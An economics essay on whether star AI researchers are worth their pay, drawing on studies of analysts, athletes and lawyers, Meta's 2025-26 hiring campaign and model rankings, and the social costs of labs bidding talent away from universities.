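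UK courts enforce a noncompete only if it protects a legitimate business interest and is no broader than necessary. Trade secrets count as such an interest, which helps explain how London-based Google DeepMind can combine noncompetes with garden leave. In 2023 the British government proposed to limit noncompetes to three months, and in late 2025 it consulted on wider changes, including a possible ban.

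Even where noncompetes are legal, they may not keep many people in their jobs. Wang and colleagues cite an estimate that they lower executives' yearly chance of leaving by only about 1.8%. A rich AI researcher can afford to wait out a restriction, and a rival that wants the researcher's future ideas may also be willing to wait.

A ban on noncompetes hurts a leading lab more than one that is catching up, because the leader has more know-how to lose and less to learn from its rivals. But in Pakes and Nitzan's theory, newcomers accept lower pay at first because they can later sell what they have learned. A one-year noncompete would prevent them from selling it until much of it was out of date, so a lab that could enforce one would keep more of its secrets but have to pay new researchers more.

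## Do star hires deliver at their new employer?

A researcher who changes employer takes their knowledge and judgement but leaves behind their colleagues, code and computing power. The bids for AI stars assume high portability, meaning that most of a star's performance survives the move. Even a modest loss could be expensive, because a star is worth extra pay only for doing better than a cheaper colleague. In the earlier example, a superstar learned something from three experiments in ten and a very good researcher from two. If the superstar's results fall by 20% after a move, they learn from only 2.4 in ten, and their lead shrinks from 1 to 0.4. The new employer then gets 40% of the advantage it paid for, and it would get none if the results fell by a third.

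Nobody seems to have measured this for star AI researchers, so the best evidence comes from other professions.

### Star analysts who changed banks

Every year the magazine *Institutional Investor* asks large investors to vote for the best share analysts, and the winners are considered the stars of their profession. *Can They Take It With Them?* (Groysberg, Lee and Nanda, 2008) followed these analysts at investment banks over nine years. The performance of those who changed banks fell immediately and had not recovered five years later. In a 2004 *Harvard Business Review* article based on research on 1,052 star analysts at 78 banks, Groysberg, Nanda and Nohria put the average fall at about 20%.

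The average hides large differences between types of move:

| How the star moved | Performance afterwards |
|---|---|
| To a weaker bank, or without teammates | The largest declines |
| To an equally strong bank | A decline for two years |
| To a stronger bank | No significant decline |
| With teammates | No significant decline |

Luck probably explains some of the decline. An analyst who becomes a star after an unusually lucky year will tend to do worse the next year at any bank. But the same should be true of analysts who move with their teams, and they showed no significant decline. Selection is harder to rule out, since strong banks may choose better people, and a star whose team will follow them may be an unusually good leader. Investors' votes may also reflect a bank's visibility, so a star who moves to a smaller bank could lose votes without doing worse work.

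An analyst relies on the bank's sales staff, data and junior researchers much as an AI researcher relies on a lab's chips, code and engineers. A star who moves to a lab with far less computing power is therefore like an analyst who joins a weaker bank. The results also favour acquihires, which let a star bring a team. But a two-year decline would be serious in AI. If a star's results fall by 20% for the first half of a four-year contract and then recover, the lab gets only 70% of the advantage it paid for, and the loss comes when the race may matter most.

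Groysberg and Lee later found that analysts hired to strengthen something a bank already did had only a short-term decline in performance, while those hired to start something new did worse in the long run. AI labs that hire stars to rebuild a failing research programme are asking them to do the harder job of starting something new.

The banks don't seem to have gained much either. The *Harvard Business Review* article reports that more than a third of the stars left their new bank within three years, and that share prices fell by an average of 0.74% when banks announced such hires. Investors may have thought that the stars would disappoint, or that the banks had paid them the entire expected gain in salary.

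### Wide receivers and punters

American football gives a cleaner comparison, because every team does the same work with the same positions and the league publishes detailed statistics. *When ‘Stars’ Migrate, Do They Still Perform Like Stars?*, by Groysberg, Lex Sant and Robin Abrahams, compares star wide receivers and punters who changed teams with those who stayed. Quarterbacks were the natural choice, but the best ones rarely change teams, as MIT ILP's *Star Power* explains.

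A wide receiver has to be in the right place when the quarterback throws, so the two need to know each other's timing. A punter, who kicks the ball to the other team, depends much less on teammates. Receivers who changed teams did worse than those who stayed, but punters who changed teams did no worse than those who stayed.

Some AI research resembles punting. Someone who invents a better training algorithm can write it in a page of code, and colleagues at any lab can test it within days. Leading a large training run is closer to playing wide receiver, because the leader has to work with the people who prepare the data, run the chips and measure the results. The highest pay seems to go to people who can direct such work, so labs may be paying most for the least portable skills. Choosing experiments is somewhere in between, because good judgement comes partly from knowing what a lab has already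 tried, and a new arrival has to learn that.

### Law firms that hired stars to catch up

Claudia Gabbioneta, Daniel Muzio and John Mawdsley studied how 2,700 star lawyers affected the 100 largest British law firms between 2000 and 2017. They used the Chambers directories, which rate lawyers and firms, both to identify the stars and to calculate the quality of each practice group. Hiring a star often lowered the quality of the group, according to Legal Futures' *Hiring star lawyers “can lower quality of service”*. This is more surprising because the measure should, if anything, overstate the quality of a group that recruits a highly rated lawyer.

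Legal Futures' *Hiring elite lawyers only works for law firms “with other stars”* reports that star hires could improve a firm's best groups but were much less likely to improve its weak ones. The researchers attribute this to strong groups knowing how to use a newcomer's skills and contacts. Muzio said some firms "panic" about losing big clients unless they can offer big names.

An AI company that starts bidding for stars after a disappointing model looks a lot like a weak practice group. It can get around the problem by hiring enough stars at once that they become the strong group. The experience of law firms that add one partner at a time doesn't show whether that strategy works. Lawyers also bring clients with them, which AI researchers don't, so the comparison may overstate how well star hires do in AI.

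### What a star does to colleagues

Other researchers at a lab may learn from a star, but they also compete with the star for money, attention and computing power. Prato and Ferraro (2018), in *Starstruck*, argued that stars usually take more from colleagues than they give back. They tested this on share analysts, using the same magazine ranking to identify stars. They expected the damage to be greatest for colleagues of low standing, who are less able to defend their share of resources. According to The Irish Times' *Why hiring ‘stars’ can do more harm than good to organisations*, Ferraro concludes that many star hires hurt a company's overall performance for this reason.

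This is a particular danger for an AI lab because its researchers share limited computing power. Suppose a lab runs 100 experiments at a time and learns something from 20 of them. It gives 20 experiments to a new star, who learns from six. If colleagues still learn from 20% of the other 80, they add 16, and the lab's total rises to 22. But if they have to spend time helping the star, or good people lose interest, their success rate might fall to 17.5%. They would then add only 14, and the lab would be paying for a star while learning from the same 20 experiments in 100 as before.

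Studies of scientists disagree about how much colleagues gain from a star. The CFO's *The casualties of the war for talent*, an article on Ferraro's work, cites research finding that when star scientists died, their co-authors' performance fell by 5% to 10%. For a star with 20 regular co-authors, that equals the work of one or two people. Deaths are a useful test because they usually have nothing to do with the co-authors' own careers. But research on scientists who left Nazi Germany found no such effect on the colleagues who remained. A newly hired star also has no long-standing co-authors at the lab, so the lab should not expect the full 5% to 10% gain in the first year.

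Kehoe and Tzabbar (2015), in *Lighting the way or stealing the shine?*, studied 456 biotechnology firms between 1973 and 2003. Stars made firms more productive but made it harder for their colleagues to become leading innovators. Firms did better on both counts when the star had broad expertise and often worked with colleagues. Of the firms in these studies, biotechnology firms are perhaps the most similar to AI start-ups, since both depend on the discoveries of a small number of scientists. A lab that hopes to find its next stars among cheap newcomers has reason to prefer a star who shares projects over a slightly more brilliant one who doesn't.

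### Attracting and repelling other people

A star may be worth hiring just because other good people will follow. Ajay Agrawal, John McHale and Alexander Oettl studied university departments of evolutionary biology in *How stars matter* (2017). Hiring a star did not raise the output of existing staff overall, because colleagues in related fields produced more and those in unrelated fields produced less. The main benefit was that the department's later recruits were better, especially at mid-ranked universities. Some of that improvement may reflect new money, since a department that can afford a star can often afford other people too.

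The middling universities are the relevant comparison for a company in Meta's position. Researchers already wanted to join OpenAI in 2025, but Meta had to convince them that its next model would be better than its last, and a famous recruit could do that more credibly than an advertisement.

But a star can also drive people away. When Meta put Alexandr Wang in charge of its AI work, Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning who had worked there since 2013, began reporting to him. LeCun left at the end of 2025 to found his own company. Soon afterwards, he said in an interview that Wang had no experience of research or of what attracts or repels researchers. LeCun had also long doubted that language models would lead to human-level intelligence, so he might have left a company devoted to them anyway.

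### Whom Meta hired, and who left

Meta's 2025 campaign is the largest test of star hiring in AI so far. Its stated aim was "personal superintelligence", or AI that surpasses human ability and helps each user with their own goals. On 30 June 2025, Mark Zuckerberg announced a new division, Meta Superintelligence Labs, and named eleven recruits besides its leaders: seven from OpenAI, two from Google DeepMind, one from Anthropic and one from the voice start-up Sesame. Shengjia Zhao, one of the seven from OpenAI, became chief scientist. Ruoming Pang joined from Apple soon afterwards, and Andrew Tulloch joined from Thinking Machines Lab that autumn.

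Two recruits, Avi Verma and Ethan Knight, went back to OpenAI within about a month. Tulloch stayed nearly a year. Albergotti reports that Tulloch delayed his departure until Meta had launched its Muse assistant and a new set of models, and that his reasons were unclear. If Tulloch joined to help build those models and stayed until they were ready, it would be odd to count him as a failure because he then resigned.

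A whole team did worse at Meta, which hired specialists from the AI safety start-up Virtue AI in June 2026, including its co-founders Bo Li, Dawn Song and Sanmi Koyejo. *메타, AI 안전 전문가들 영입 3개월 만에 해고* (전, 2026), from the Korean news site iNews24, reports that Meta let the recruits go about three months later and blamed a clash of working styles. A spokesperson said in Gold (2026), *Meta parts ways with Virtue AI*, that the arrangement "didn't work out as planned". Moving with colleagues evidently doesn't guarantee a good fit, despite what happened with the share analysts. But an employer that treats hires as options should be willing to drop one after three months.

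In the LinkedIn data, Meta as a whole lost slightly more research scientists than it hired in the year to August 2026. But it cut about 600 jobs in its AI division in October 2025, sparing the new group that most of the stars had joined. So some of those who left were probably people Meta chose to cut, and most of them were not stars.

Meta could still attract well-known researchers. Luke Metz joined in August 2026, according to Fried (2026), *Meta hires OpenAI veteran Luke Metz*. He had co-founded Thinking Machines Lab, then returned to OpenAI earlier that year. Someone who changes employer that often has little time to recover from any decline in performance that follows a move.

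### How good are Meta's new models?

Meta's models improved greatly after the campaign. The new division's first model, Muse Spark, came out on 8 April 2026 (Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark*), a year after the disappointing Llama 4. By early September Meta was saying it had caught up with Anthropic and OpenAI (Wheatley, 2026, *Meta says it has caught up with Anthropic and OpenAI*).

Independent tests partly supported that. The testing firm Artificial Analysis combines several tests into one index of ability, and on 2 September it ranked Muse Spark 1.3 third, behind two Claude models (24/7 Wall St.'s *Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 Scores 62 on Intelligence Index, Sits Third Overall* (2026)). The version it ranked was open only to selected partners. In October Meta released Muse Wonder and a stronger version, Muse Wonder Full, which tied with Claude Sonnet 5.5 for second place (Chen's *Meta Muse Wonder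 Full Ties Claude Sonnet 5.5 on AI* (2026)). Muse Wonder Full scored 56, two points behind Claude Opus 5.5 and three ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

Two weeks later, on 27 October, Artificial Analysis (2026) revised its index, replacing some tests and basing 60% of the total on private questions or answers. Models from Anthropic and OpenAI then held the top five places and Google's Gemini 4 Argon came sixth, so Muse Wonder Full was joint sixth at best. It still led one of the nine tests, on work with PDF documents. The ordinary Muse Wonder scored 44, against 58 for Claude Opus 5.5.

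Meta may have tuned its models to well-known tests, which would explain why they did worse on an index with more private ones. But the revision also gave more weight to scientific work, and Meta's models could be weaker at that. Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026) presents evidence against tuning. Meta compared its models on tasks it had trained for and tasks it hadn't, and found that Muse Wonder Full did better on the unfamiliar ones than it would have expected from the older Muse Spark 1.3. However, Meta chose both sets of tasks, and a comparison with its own older model doesn't show how Muse Wonder Full compares with rivals' models.

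Meta's results on cost are also mixed. Muse Wonder costs $6.95 per task on the revised index, over five times as much as OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, which scores 11 points higher. Meta leads among cheaper models. Its small model Muse Ember scores 36 at $0.14 per task, while Claude Haiku 5.5 costs $0.41 for the same score, according to Artificial Analysis' *Meta's Muse Ember is the cheapest model scoring 36* (2026). Choosing Muse Ember would save a customer $270 million on a billion tasks. These are prices, not Meta's own costs, so Meta may be subsidising some of that saving. Still, with billions of users, Meta has more to gain from a cheap model than most of its rivals do.

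There is little sign yet that Meta has gained much commercially from selling models. In Menlo's 2026 survey, all the companies outside the leading three, including Meta, together received only 5% of what American companies spent on direct access to language models. The survey came before Muse Wonder, however, and Meta earns most of its money from advertising, where better AI could raise profits without appearing in Menlo's figures.

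### The labs that didn't match the offers

The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI said they would not match Meta's offers, and both companies still have better models than Meta. Anthropic leads the revised index, and its research staff grew quickly while Meta's shrank slightly. Dario Amodei refused on grounds of fairness, arguing that a person should not earn ten times as much as an equally skilled colleague because Zuckerberg happened to pick their name.

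Many of Anthropic's staff grew rich on its rising shares, and OpenAI paid special awards to keep people, so we can't conclude from their loyalty that star pay is unnecessary. A lab whose shares are not rising could not count on the same loyalty.

The two labs were also well ahead of Meta when the bidding began. They still ranked well above it in late 2026, but Meta may have gained more ground since the spring of 2025 than OpenAI, which was already near the top. A fair comparison would need a second company that was as far behind as Meta and had as much money, but didn't hire stars.

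Moonshot, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models, has the results closest to Meta's. On the version of the index in use in mid-October, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 55, one point behind Muse Wonder Full. On the revised version, it scored 46, two points ahead of the ordinary Muse Wonder. Moonshot did this in China, where top researchers earn about $14 million a year. But it already had a strong research team in 2025, so we can't infer from its success what Meta's old team would have achieved.

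### Why Meta's case can't settle the argument

The effect of the hires is hard to isolate because nobody can observe Meta without them, and the company changed much else at the same time. It put new people in charge, rebuilt its software and trained Muse Wonder at Prometheus, a new data centre that draws about a gigawatt of power. It is also carrying out a three-year plan to spend over $600 billion on AI in the United States (MediaPost's *Meta Hires Thinking Machines Lab Co-Founder For 'Superintelligence' Efforts* (2026)).

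If Meta gave 50 people $100 million each over four years (a guess at the scale, not a reported figure), it would spend $1.25 billion a year on them, compared with about $200 billion a year under the spending plan. The stars would pay for themselves if they made that spending 0.63% more effective. But nobody could see an improvement that small in a ranking of models, especially since spending on this scale should have produced better models anyway.

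Meta's recovery should therefore change people's minds only slightly. Someone might start out thinking it equally likely that the stars mattered and that they didn't. They might give Meta a 75% chance of getting close to the leaders by late 2026 if the stars mattered, and a 60% chance if they didn't, because Meta would still have new computing power and publicly known methods. Seeing Meta get close should then raise their belief that the stars mattered from 50% to about 56%. Someone who thinks Meta had almost no chance without the stars should raise their belief much more, but whether Meta needed them is the point in dispute.

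The departures don't refute the strategy either, since defenders of star pay expect most hires to fail. If 5% of hires succeed, 50 hires would produce two or three successes on average, and outsiders may never learn who they were. It is also unclear when to judge the hires. If AI stars need two years to return to their earlier performance, as analysts at equally strong banks did, Meta's first recruits won't do so until the summer of 2027. But if their main contribution was know-how from OpenAI and Google, most of its value has already gone.

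Meta could learn more about whether its star hires deliver. Many researchers turned down its offers, and it knows which projects went ahead without the people it wanted for them. If those projects did about as well as similar ones that got their star, the stars probably added little. The comparison would be imperfect because people who accept an offer may differ from those who refuse. Meta also has little reason to publish the result after spending so much on its recruits.

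## Is pay that makes sense for a company also good for society?

Even if Meta's star researchers were worth what Meta paid them, part of the value they brought to Meta came from other companies. In a five-way race for $1 trillion, a hire who improves one lab's research by 0.1% is worth $160 million to that lab but costs the other four $40 million each, so the five labs together gain nothing. Society gains only if the researcher's work makes AI better, cheaper, or useful sooner.

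The economist Robert Frank, who developed the theory of winner-take-all markets with Philip Cook, gave a simpler example in The American Prospect. If a top lawyer improves a client's odds in a $1 billion lawsuit by 1%, it makes sense for the client to pay several million dollars for that lawyer. People defend star researchers' pay with almost the same argument. But the other side can reason the same way. If each side pays an extra $5 million for a better lawyer, the odds return to where they were and both clients are $5 million worse off. Frank accepts that better arguments help the legal system as a whole, though much less than they help each client.

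Rivalry of this kind can use up most of a prize. With five equal labs and r at 1, each lab gains $1.6 billion from doing 1% more research (0.01 × 0.2 × 0.8 × $1 trillion). It therefore keeps expanding until 1% more research costs $1.6 billion, which happens when it is spending $160 billion. The five labs together spend $800 billion to win $1 trillion. If they had all spent a tenth as much, each would still have had a 20% chance of winning. Suppose the extra $720 billion of research makes AI only $300 billion more valuable to everyone, customers included. The labs have then spent $420 billion more on that research than society gained from it, even though each lab acted rationally.

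Epoch AI thinks the race could in principle push spending beyond what is socially valuable, and compares it to high-frequency trading, where firms spend huge sums to trade slightly faster. The comparison is probably too harsh, because a faster trade mostly changes who makes the profit, whereas customers can use a better model. They benefit whenever the model is worth more to them than its price. A lab ignores that benefit when it decides how much to bid, so its bid can be too low for society as well as too high. It may also ignore the harm to others if racing leads it to release an unsafe model.

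### Transfers and real costs

Most of a star's pay is no loss to society. When a company gives a researcher $100 million in shares, that wealth moves from its other shareholders to the researcher. The payment itself uses up no labour, chips or electricity, unlike most of a lab's other spending. People may still object to the inequality, and Frank points out that competition does not make a salary fair.

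When a lab hires a researcher, society loses the work she would otherwise have done. Suppose a professor's published research is worth $30 million a year to the world, though her university earns almost nothing from it. At a lab, her work would be worth $20 million a year to the world, and the lab would keep half of that. She would also bring the lab $40 million a year in expected profit taken from its rivals. The lab can therefore pay her up to $50 million a year, even though the world loses $10 million a year when she moves. If her work at the lab were worth $100 million a year to the world instead, the world would gain $70 million a year. The lab could afford to pay her $50 million in either case, so we can't tell from her salary whether the move was good for society.

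High pay also attracts people who will never be stars. In *Winner-Take-All Markets*, Frank and Cook (1995) argue that these markets waste talent because people who enter ignore how much they reduce everyone else's chance of winning. Suppose several people compete for one job, and the most talented gets it and is paid the full value of their work. Depending on talent, each contestant's work in that job is equally likely to be worth anything from zero to $100 million. The losers produce nothing, and each contestant gives up other work worth $2 million. People keep entering until their average winnings fall to $2 million, which happens when there are 49 of them. The winner's work is then worth $98 million on average, exactly as much as the 49 contestants gave up. With only six contestants, the winner's work would be worth $86 million on average and the contestants would give up $12 million,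 leaving society $74 million better off.

AI research is less wasteful than this, because people who never get a $100 million offer can still do useful research. Frank's remedy is to tax the winners more heavily, which would send some contestants into other work and might raise total output. If a star would have done the same work for much less, taxing the excess pay, or rent, would not change the work they do. But labs hire internationally, so a country that taxed stars far more than other countries did could lose some of them.

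### Who leaves universities

Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues (2026) provide the best evidence on where companies get their AI researchers. In *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need*, they linked published papers to US Census Bureau records of jobs and earnings and followed 42,000 AI researchers from 2001 to 2021. The table gives earnings at the 99th percentile in 2015 dollars.

| | 2001 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
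| Industry | $595,000 | $1.94 million |
| Universities | $301,000 | $392,000 |
| Gap | $294,000 | about $1.5 million |

The gap grew by about 400% in AI, compared with 75% across all sciences. It is surely larger today, since the data end before ChatGPT's release and the $100 million offers. The industry figures also leave out unexercised options and gains on shares.

Industry employed 48% of these AI researchers in 2001 and 68% by 2019. The share of university AI researchers who left for industry each year rose from 2.2% to 3.4% through the 2010s and into the early 2020s. Most of those who left were young. In 2021, 6.6% of researchers under 40 left, compared with 1.1% of those aged 40 or over. About 70% of those who left were still in industry five years later. After 2017, when Google researchers published the transformer paper, the share of young researchers moving to large, long-established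 companies each year rose from 2.6% to 3.8%, while the share moving to other companies stayed at 2.6%.

In the same data, however, the number of AI researchers at universities roughly tripled, from 3,800 in the early 2000s to 12,000 around 2020, while the number in industry rose from 3,500 to 22,500. Universities' share shrank because industry grew faster, though universities may also have lost many of their best people.

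Akcigit and colleagues also compared researchers who left for industry with researchers who moved between universities. Three years later, those in industry earned 63% more relative to the comparison group. They published about 65% fewer papers a year and were 30 percentage points less likely to publish any. Their patents rose by 530%, but from only about 0.06 a year. The average researcher who left for industry therefore produced about 1.4 fewer papers and about 0.3 more patents a year.

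Anyone can build on a published paper, whereas a patent's owner can stop others from using the invention. Akcigit and colleagues therefore suggest that these moves may speed up commercial use but slow the spread of knowledge. They did not measure that spread directly, and they decline to judge how many researchers universities should have. Counts of papers and patents also miss much of what researchers produce at a company, such as improvements to a chatbot that millions of people use.

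### Research that companies neglect

Miserocchi and colleagues estimate that researchers' moves to six large technology companies reduce published research by about 1,000 AI papers and 2,000 other computer science papers a year. The estimate is rough, because researchers may publish unusually many papers just before a move to attract offers. Those who moved later produced more highly cited AI papers but fewer highly cited papers in other areas of computer science. Companies may therefore be improving AI research while weakening neighbouring fields.

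Other studies disagree about the effect on AI research itself. *The private sector is hoarding AI researchers* (Jurowetzki, Hain and colleagues, 2025) found that researchers' work tended to become less novel and have less impact after they moved to industry. But one of the studies summarised in *Quantifying the Knowledge Proximity Between Academic and Industry Research* (2026) found that industry teams' papers were more likely to be disruptive and highly cited. Companies hire many of the best people, so industry papers could be better even if moving made nobody more productive.

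Companies may also move their own scientists to more profitable work. 凤凰网科技, citing the Financial Times, reported in July 2026 that Google had reassigned most of the original authors of AlphaFold, its system for predicting the structure of proteins. John Jumper, who won his Nobel Prize for AlphaFold, worked on AI coding for a time before leaving for Anthropic. Companies can sell coding tools immediately, whereas much of the benefit of protein research goes to patients and other laboratories. Google's Pushmeet Kohli replied that its science team had broadened its work without changing direction. Better coding tools may also speed up biological research.

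Society may lose independent experts too. Between May and July 2026, Google and Anthropic hired three leading economists who study AI's effect on jobs (Tiku, 2026, *Why tech companies are poaching top economists*). They may do the same research as before, but the public has more reason to doubt it. In *Why We Opted Not to Work at the AI Labs*, Chandar and Frazier (2026) warn that society could lose the expertise it needs to govern AI companies. But AI companies also hire people for safety research, which could benefit everyone. Just after winning the top prize in mathematics, for example, Jacob Tsimerman announced that he was joining OpenAI's safety division.

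Lower pay at AI labs would not necessarily keep professors at universities. Joey Gonzalez, a computer scientist at Berkeley, expects most colleagues on leave at AI labs to stay there because universities can't offer similar computing power, according to 张 in *美国顶尖教授批量离校加入OpenAI、Anthropic等AI巨头*. Their students then lose teachers with recent industry experience. A lab that treats its hires as options has no reason to consider that loss. Two of the Virtue AI specialists whom Meta soon dropped, Sanmi Koyejo and Bo Li, had come from Stanford and the University of Illinois.

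### Should universities compete?

Universities can't match the companies' pay, and Sanders and Schneier (2026) argue in *Why Sky-High Pay for AI Researchers Is Bad*, published in *Nature*, that universities shouldn't try. They reject the idea of the lone genius, citing evidence that papers by larger teams have more impact and noting that hundreds of scientists worked together to detect gravitational waves. They also argue that a well-run institution can outlast any of its members. They want universities to raise pay for doctoral students and postdocs, limit its growth for famous professors, and reward work that serves the public.

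Their template for public AI research is Apertus, a language model built by two Swiss universities and the country's national supercomputing centre. Its makers have published the model, its code, its training data and its development process. They aim to provide trustworthy AI for industry and public administration, including in local European languages that a company pursuing the largest market might neglect. They do not try to compete with frontier labs.

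The evidence about teams supports equal pay less strongly than Sanders and Schneier suggest. A large team may achieve more than a small one and still depend on a leader who would be hard to replace. In Rosen's theory, a good leader is more valuable in a larger team, because their decisions affect more people's work.

They also hope intellectual freedom will attract researchers, and cite evidence that industry jobs allowing publication can pay about 20% less than similar jobs that don't. But 20% off the $1.94 million that top industry researchers earned in 2021 leaves $1.55 million, about four times what their university counterparts earned. Freedom to publish would therefore keep only researchers who value it far more than average, or who also value other things about university life.

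### The case for high pay

High pay gives people a reason to enter a valuable field. The number of AI researchers in the Census data grew from 6,800 in the early 2000s to 34,000 around 2020, though pay was surely not the only reason. But training takes years, so a sudden rise in pay like the one in 2025 mostly enriches people already in the field. It is also unclear whether students need a remote chance of earning $100 million to join it when ordinary researchers at frontier labs earn about $1 million a year.

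Bidding can also move researchers to places where they produce more. Anca Dragan, a Berkeley professor, joined DeepMind because her research on the safety of frontier models needed its data, computing power and budget. Competition tends to send the best people to the largest companies, as in Terviö's model. But this is good for society only if the larger company gets more out of these people by serving customers better, not by taking profit from rivals or keeping talent away from them.

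When researchers change employers, they also spread knowledge. A discovery that leaks is worth much less to the lab that made it, but society keeps most of that lost value because rivals can use the discovery sooner and competition passes some of the benefit to customers. However, labs have less reason to pay for research if they expect their discoveries to leak too quickly.

FEE's *Confusion over Our "Winner-Take-All" Society* (2019), a commentary from a free-market group, objects that Frank and Cook overlook how competition raises productivity and so benefits other people. Frank accepts that rivals' investments can improve a product, but argues that they keep investing after the extra improvement is worth less than it costs.

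### Who will train the next experts?

Companies that bid for experts may also stop training new ones. Luis Garicano's *The AI Becker problem*, published in Silicon Continent, names this problem after the economist Gary Becker, who explained why companies are reluctant to teach skills to workers whom rivals can hire away. Professional firms got around this by giving juniors routine work that paid for their training. A law firm could charge clients $400 to $600 an hour for a new lawyer to review contracts, but AI can now do much of that work.

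Suppose a junior costs a company $300,000 a year and does routine work worth the same amount. If AI can do that work for $20,000, employing the junior costs the company an extra $280,000 a year, or $840,000 over three years of training. The training might make the junior $2 million more productive over a career, which would be well worth the cost to society. But rivals can bid up the junior's pay afterwards, so each company prefers to hire people that others have trained.

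Garicano's evidence is tentative. Unemployment among new American graduates had risen 30% since the pandemic, compared with 18% for all workers, and one analysis of LinkedIn profiles found that hiring of new graduates had fallen 25%. He acknowledges that other causes, such as overhiring in 2021, could explain part of this.

AI labs are less exposed to the problem than law firms, because universities train many of the labs' researchers. But the labs weaken that training when they hire professors away. Miserocchi and colleagues cite a study by Michael Gofman and Zhao Jin, who found that students founded fewer start-ups after AI professors left for industry.

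Governments could pay for some of the training, as Singapore does by refunding up to 90% of wages while companies provide certified courses. Garicano also suggests that competitors could share the cost. If all the frontier labs contributed to a common training fund, none could save money by leaving training to the others.
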